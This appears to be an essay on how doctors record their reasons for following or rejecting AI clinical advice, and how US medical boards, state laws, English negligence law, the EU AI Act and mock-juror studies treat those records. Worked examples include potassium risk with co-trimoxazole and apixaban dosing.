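> On 12 Oct 2026, I asked an AI tool how to treat a urinary infection, giving the patient's age (78), ramipril, spironolactone, K 4.8 and eGFR 48. It advised co-trimoxazole for 7 days without blood tests. I checked this against Crellin, BMJ 2018, which reports 18 extra cases of high potassium per 1,000 among patients taking both drugs. The effect on deaths is uncertain. The patient is allergic to cefalexin and had a tendon rupture on ciprofloxacin, and the bacteria resist nitrofurantoin, so I prescribed co-trimoxazole, but with blood tests. I paused spironolactone and continued ramipril. K and creatinine will be tested on 14, 16 and 20 Oct, and Dr Shah will act on the results. If K is above 5.5, Dr Shah will hold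 the antibiotic and retest within 24 hours. If K is 6.0 or more, Dr Shah will send the patient to the emergency department. Spironolactone will restart on 20 Oct if K is 5.0 or less. The patient knows the reasons for this plan and which symptoms to report.

A colleague who sees a potassium of 5.7 on Wednesday can act on this without phoning anyone, and can also see that the pause in spironolactone is meant to be temporary.

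### The same case in reverse

Now suppose cefalexin is available and the tool correctly advises avoiding co-trimoxazole, because taking it with ramipril and spironolactone can raise potassium dangerously. The doctor has seen that warning in her prescribing software for years. She assumes the advice is another routine alert and prescribes co-trimoxazole without a blood test.

Pharmacy Times' *Recognizing Drug-Drug Interactions to Prevent Sudden Death* acknowledges that alert fatigue can lead people to overlook this interaction. The software it describes sends an alert when a patient takes either type of drug, so a doctor may see much the same warning for a patient whose added risk is 2 in 1,000 as for one whose added risk is 18 in 1,000. Most of the warnings she has dismissed were probably for patients at the lower risk.

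She can't rely on her own experience to learn whether she is wrong to ignore the warning. If she has ignored it for 50 patients on ramipril alone, there is a 90% chance that none of them had an extra episode of high potassium (0.998⁵⁰). Even with 50 patients on both drugs, the chance is 40% (0.982⁵⁰).

The full entry for rejected advice on a serious matter would have caught the mistake, because it has to give a reason specific to the patient. "Routine alert" would be equally true of almost anyone. To find a better reason, she would have to look at this woman's drugs, potassium and kidney function, and all three support the warning. Forming a view first wouldn't have helped, since her view was "co-trimoxazole, as usual", and she had no reason to check the answer because she didn't intend to follow it.

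## How medical boards and courts treat the record

The doctor who prescribed co-trimoxazole wrote her note for the next clinician. If the patient comes to harm, a medical board or a court may read the same note to find out whether the doctor used her own judgment.

### What US medical boards expect

State medical boards license and discipline US physicians. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its advice:

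- If she follows a recommendation, she should be ready to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care (the care a reasonably competent physician would give), even if the patient does well.
- If she departs from a recommendation, she should document why, and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.
- Once a tool has produced a result, the record must show how she used it or will use it.

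A physician needs a reason for following an AI tool's advice but has to write her reason down only when she departs from it, so agreeing takes slightly less work than disagreeing. The extra work might prevent some careless overrides of an accurate tool, like those by the dermatologists who rejected nine in ten useful corrections, but it would also discourage overrides that protect patients from a poor one. Writing one line of reasoning in either case removes the difference.

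The FSMB adds that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would not uphold the standard of care. This is too narrow for many treatment decisions, though the word "generally" allows other reasons. Either drug would have been acceptable for the man with nerve pain, and his job as a driver could have been a good reason to choose the one the tool didn't recommend.

The FSMB expects physicians to offer a reasonable interpretation of how a tool reached its answer, even though they often can't tell, and to explain why following or ignoring the answer meets the standard of care. Justifying the decision is usually easier than interpreting the tool. The doctor with the apixaban question can justify 2.5 mg from the label without knowing anything about the model. But she can only guess why the model recommended 5 mg, because the reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced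 its answer.

The duty to record how a result was used, read literally, covers even a lookup that confirmed a routine plan. Boards will probably care more about advice that shaped a risky treatment, since the FSMB wants their scrutiny to increase as a tool's function comes closer to practising medicine. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of all board disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before physicians had LLMs.

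The FSMB also advises physicians to tell patients when and how AI is used in their care, and to get consent before applying a tool, because the patient's data may go into it. Many physicians may be less open with patients than this.

### Which of these expectations are binding

The FSMB's report is guidance for state boards and doesn't bind physicians directly. Some boards have since adopted their own positions.

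The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* (2026) repeat much of the FSMB's wording. A physician should be ready to explain why she followed AI advice and should document why she departed from it. The board left out the FSMB's sentence about recording how she used every result, but it expects every record to include her clinical decision-making. The statements interpret existing law and don't create new standards, but the board's staff use them as criteria in investigations and prosecutions.

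North Carolina's board also says that a physician can't blame the electronic record for failing to recommend a test or prompt a follow-up. Such a board would be unlikely to excuse a ward team that did nothing because no sepsis alert had fired.

The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025) states explicitly that physicians may face discipline, from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence. Physicians must tell patients when they use AI in their care, what it does, what its limits are and who is responsible for the final decision. The policy does not specifically require them to chart AI advice or their reasons for rejecting it. Its authority comes from the state's Medical Practice Act, under which failing to understand or oversee AI properly could count as unprofessional conduct.

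Statutes bind physicians regardless of what their board has published. *From Innovation To Regulation*, a review by the law firm Mintz, describes state laws on AI in insurance decisions, clinical decision support and chatbots. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates to the medical board's standards and tell patients they are using it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. As enacted, neither law requires physicians to record why they followed or rejected an AI's advice.

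| Source | Legal status | Main duty for a physician using AI |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB report | Guidance for state boards | Record how she used the output and why she departed from it |
| North Carolina statements | The board's interpretation of existing law, used in investigations | Document departures, and be ready to explain why she followed advice |
| New Mexico policy | Board policy, with discipline under a state act | Oversee the tool and tell patients about it |
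| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Statute | Review AI-created records and tell patients about the AI |

State boards' guidance may become more uniform. On 19 May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for them (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group's task includes documentation and consent, but it will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no supervision, so a physician who asks a chatbot about a dose is not its main concern.

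### The negligence test

A medical board decides whether a physician keeps her licence, while a court decides whether an injured patient receives compensation. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines how English courts should treat doctors who use diagnostic AI. It is one scholar's account of English law and leaves out generative AI, so applying it to an LLM's advice on a prescription extends its argument.

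The English test for medical negligence comes from two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had given him neither relaxant drugs nor restraint. Medical practice varied at the time, and the patient lost. The case established that a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend a practice that lacks one by showing that many colleagues follow it.

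Under this test, the doctor with the apixaban question would struggle to defend a 5 mg dose, because the label recommends 2.5 mg for her patient and an AI tool's answer is not a body of medical opinion.

The case is harder when a doctor rejects advice from a tool that is more accurate than the average doctor. Berz argues that the tool's higher average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige her to follow it. To show negligence, a patient would have to show that the tool's advantage was decisive for that patient and that doctor.

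A specialist can be right to overrule a tool that is more accurate than the average doctor. Suppose that, on some type of question, the tool is right 90% of the time, the average doctor 80% and a particular specialist 95%. If the tool's and the specialist's errors are independent, the tool alone is right on 4.5% of questions and the specialist alone on 9.5%, so the tool is right in about 32% of their disagreements. Under a rule based on the average doctor, she would have to defer to the tool in all of them.

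Berz gives two further reasons against a duty to follow the tool. First, doctors who prescribe a drug can rely on a regulator having tested it against clear standards, but current approval of medical AI offers no comparable assurance, and doctors can rarely judge whether the training data resemble their patients. Second, a tool that performs well on average can still perform poorly for patients with rare conditions or from minorities underrepresented in the data. A duty to follow it would then improve care overall at the expense of those patients.

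The argument about opacity seems weaker when a tool has done well in large trials on similar patients. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that they are effective. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz's position allows for a similar duty, but makes it depend on more than accuracy.

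### When a doctor has to explain her departure

In Berz's view, a doctor should have to justify rejecting an AI recommendation only if all of these conditions hold:

- Regulators have approved the tool, and she is using it for its intended purpose.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England, has endorsed it for cases like this one.
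- She can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

English courts already treat clinical guidelines in much the same way. Following a guideline is strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guideline itself is flawed. Departing from one isn't automatically negligent, but a doctor who does so without explanation risks being found negligent.

Berz accepts not using an endorsed tool if the patient gives an informed refusal or the case is well outside what the tool was designed for. General unease or a few bad experiences wouldn't be enough. "Routine alert" would therefore be an inadequate defence, as well as being an inadequate note.

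The condition that a doctor can understand the recommendation is hard to apply. Berz suggests meeting it with tools such as LIME, which explain a classifier's result only approximately. She also notes that explanations can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. A court that relied on such an explanation might conclude that a doctor understood the recommendation when the doctor had only seen a plausible explanation of it.

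A doctor who follows an endorsed tool is within reasonable practice to begin with, but she may still be negligent if she uses it outside its intended scope or ignores clinical evidence that contradicts it. Berz adds that relying on a tool known to give inconsistent answers could also be negligent, which matters for LLMs.

### Proving that the decision caused the harm

The patient must also prove causation on the balance of probabilities, that is, that the doctor's negligence more likely than not caused the harm. Group statistics rarely settle this for one person. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether a doubled risk might be enough.

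The reasoning behind a doubling is simple. If a drug multiplies the risk of an injury by R and only adds cases, then among people who took the drug and had the injury:

share of injuries due to the drug = (R − 1) ÷ R

This share exceeds 50% when R exceeds 2. In Crellin's study, the odds of high potassium were 2.27 times as high with trimethoprim as with amoxicillin, which gives about 56%. Fralick's odds ratio for sudden death, 1.54, gives 35%. On these figures alone, a patient harmed by high potassium would narrowly meet the test, while the family of a patient who died suddenly would not.

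English judges have been reluctant to accept such figures in place of direct proof, and the confidence intervals in this research show why. A potassium result from day 3 would be much better evidence of what happened to the patient than either ratio, so monitoring can matter to a court as well as to the patient.

### What courts infer from missing records

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party because evidence the party should have created or kept is missing. Berz compares two cases, neither about AI.

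In *Keefe* (2010), the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's arguments more sceptically because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused a claimant's request to draw an inference from the defendant's failure to produce a call log, because there had been no duty to preserve it.

Whether a court can draw an inference from missing AI records may therefore depend on whether someone had a duty to keep them, and whether that duty was meant to protect the kind of information that is missing. The inference makes the court more willing to accept the patient's version of what happened, but the patient still has to prove the case.

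Berz suggests that, under *Shawe-Lincoln*, missing records of how a doctor weighed AI advice might count against the defence. The court refused to draw that inference in *Shawe-Lincoln*, so the case seems better authority for the limits of the principle. *Keefe* supports her more directly, but it concerned an employer's legal duty to measure noise, which is much clearer than a doctor's duty to save a chatbot's answer.

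This bears on the practice of deleting AI transcripts for fear of malpractice claims. Deletion under a settled policy may do a hospital little harm where nothing requires it to keep the transcripts. Once a law or the hospital's own rules do require it, the gap could hurt the hospital more than the transcript would have. (American courts have their own rules on lost evidence, so the English cases can't settle what a US hospital should do.)

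Rulings on AI advice to physicians would be a better guide than analogies with noise and telephone calls, but recent litigation over chatbots doesn't provide any. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes five lawsuits over harm to minors that were settled in January 2026. Settlements set no precedent, and these cases concerned what chatbots told young people rather than physicians' use of chatbots.

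### The European duty to keep logs

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations or professionals that use them) to monitor how the systems operate and keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser may therefore fall outside the duty, even if she uses it for a riskier decision than one made with a covered device.

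Berz wrote when most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The August 2028 date should apply to medical devices, because it covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

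Breaking the duty could lead to more than a regulator's fine. In Germany, for example, a person can claim damages from someone who broke a law meant to protect them, if the breach caused the harm. Missing logs would also strengthen the case for an adverse inference.

Patients can bring medical claims well over six months after treatment. If a patient has a bleed a year after starting apixaban, a hospital that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum will have no log of the original advice. The doctor's note may then be the only evidence of what the tool recommended and why she changed it.

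### How liability could push doctors towards standard care

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how existing US law would probably treat a physician who follows or rejects AI advice. The outcome depends on whether the advice is right and whether it matches standard care:

| AI advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
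|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right | No harm | Harm, liability likely |
| Standard care, wrong | Harm, liability unlikely | No harm |
| Non-standard care, right | No harm | Harm, liability unlikely |
| Non-standard care, wrong | Harm, liability likely | No harm |

In both cells where liability is likely, the physician gave non-standard care and the patient was harmed. The legally safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. This protects patients from bad advice, such as a double dose of apixaban, but it also discourages physicians from acting when a tool correctly identifies a patient who needs non-standard care.

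In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected AI advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made a physician look more reasonable. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting it and giving standard care didn't provide similar protection.

### What mock jurors made of a radiologist who disagreed with AI

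In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a radiologist and an AI system disagree. US adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows roughly what share of participants sided with the patient:

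| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist didn't | 73% | 79% |

An AI that had found the problem clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. An AI that had missed it too gave little protection.

Fewer participants sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms. The share fell from 73% to about half in the brain bleed case, but only slightly in the cancer case. Without that information, people may assume that an AI that was right this time is nearly always right. A hospital that knows its tool's false alarm rate therefore has both a legal and a clinical reason to keep the figure.

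These figures also give a rough idea of how strongly the fear of blame could push a physician to follow AI advice. Suppose she disagrees with the tool and thinks the probability that it is right is q. If she overrides it and it was right, the patient comes to harm and 73% of jurors blame her. If she follows it and it was wrong, the patient comes to equal harm and 50% blame her. A physician who cared only about blame would follow the tool whenever:

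q × 73% > (1 − q) × 50%

That is true when q is above 41%, so she would follow advice she thought was probably wrong if she put its chance of being right between 41% and 50%. The figures for cancer give a threshold of about 45%. Defensive following is therefore a concern, though on these numbers the incentive is modest. The incentive would almost disappear if jurors knew the AI's false alarm rate in the brain bleed case.

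The calculation treats individual opinions as verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most disputes never reach a jury. The experiment also varied the AI's finding and the information about its errors, but not the quality of the radiologist's note, so it can't show how much a good written reason would have helped.

### Who should bear the liability

The American Medical Association argues that physicians shouldn't bear the risk alone. In its survey *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, and respondents ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions they wanted.

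In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also criticises indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's losses when a patient sues. The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November, and the association will seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

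The case for sharing liability is strong where a physician couldn't have discovered the fault. A hospital may choose the tool, and the developer may change the model without telling its users. An earlier AMA framework on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves) sensibly bases responsibility on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

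The opposing view also has a legal basis. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Law360, connects the FSMB's guidance to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The thinking then was that Congress needn't regulate some decision-support software because physicians still made the decisions. It would be inconsistent to exempt software for that reason and then excuse the physician because the software decided. Making vendors liable too would avoid that inconsistency, as long as physicians remained responsible for their own part.

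The proposed protection for rejecting advice could be too broad. If it means only that disagreeing with an AI isn't in itself evidence of negligence, it matches Berz's view and would give physicians less reason to follow AI advice just to protect themselves. But if it covers whatever a physician does after rejecting the advice, it would protect the doctor who dismissed a correct warning about potassium without checking the patient's other drugs, and patients would be harmed by that kind of carelessness.

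Sharing liability also makes good records more important, because a physician without the saved prompt may find it hard to prove that the product was defective. The AMA's principles, summarised by Imaging Technology News, call for appropriate documentation when AI directly affects medical decisions or the record.

### Whether a documented override helps or hurts

Physicians understandably fear documenting overrides. If the tool was right, a line such as "AI advised admission, I disagreed" gives the patient's lawyer proof that the physician had a warning and rejected it. The mock-juror results suggest that such proof would matter to jurors.

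Leaving the AI's advice out of the note protects a doctor only if nobody can find it elsewhere. An AI system built into the hospital's records may log its advice automatically, and a lawyer could then show that she received the warning but left no sign of having considered it. She would also lose her best defence, that the decision was reasonable given what she knew. A note such as "Sent home: two normal heart tracings and troponin tests, pain reproduced by pressing on the chest" shows a colleague or a court what she weighed, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. Writing only "disagreed" discloses that she rejected the warning but gives no reasons to defend her decision.

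Consumer and labour groups want overrides documented for another reason, which is to show whether a physician's supervision is real. On 30 July 2026, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked the FSMB to press for such records. They argued that boards should require documentation of when clinicians intervene, override or reject AI outputs. They also want a record of every AI-assisted clinical interaction, showing the information the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

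Their letter followed a dispute in Utah over an AI system that renews prescriptions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that in the first phase, a physician reviews each decision before it goes to a pharmacy, and in a later phase, physicians would review decisions afterwards. The state's medical board asked for an immediate suspension in April, partly because nobody had consulted it before the launch. The state refused, saying that physician review already kept the programme at the standard of care. A physician's approval on every renewal can't show whether the state is right, because approvals look the same whether she studied the patient's history or only clicked a button.

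A record of overrides can help show whether a physician reviewed recommendations carefully, but only alongside an estimate of the tool's accuracy. Suppose a physician reviews 100 renewals and overrides none. If the tool is right 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all 100 were right (0.99¹⁰⁰), so her record is consistent with careful review. If the tool is right only 90% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 38,000, and she has almost certainly missed errors. A board that counted only overrides could penalise physicians with good tools, or encourage them to reject a few correct recommendations to look attentive.

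An automatic log outside the patient's notes could meet the demand for a record of every interaction, but the physician still has to write down her reason for a serious decision.
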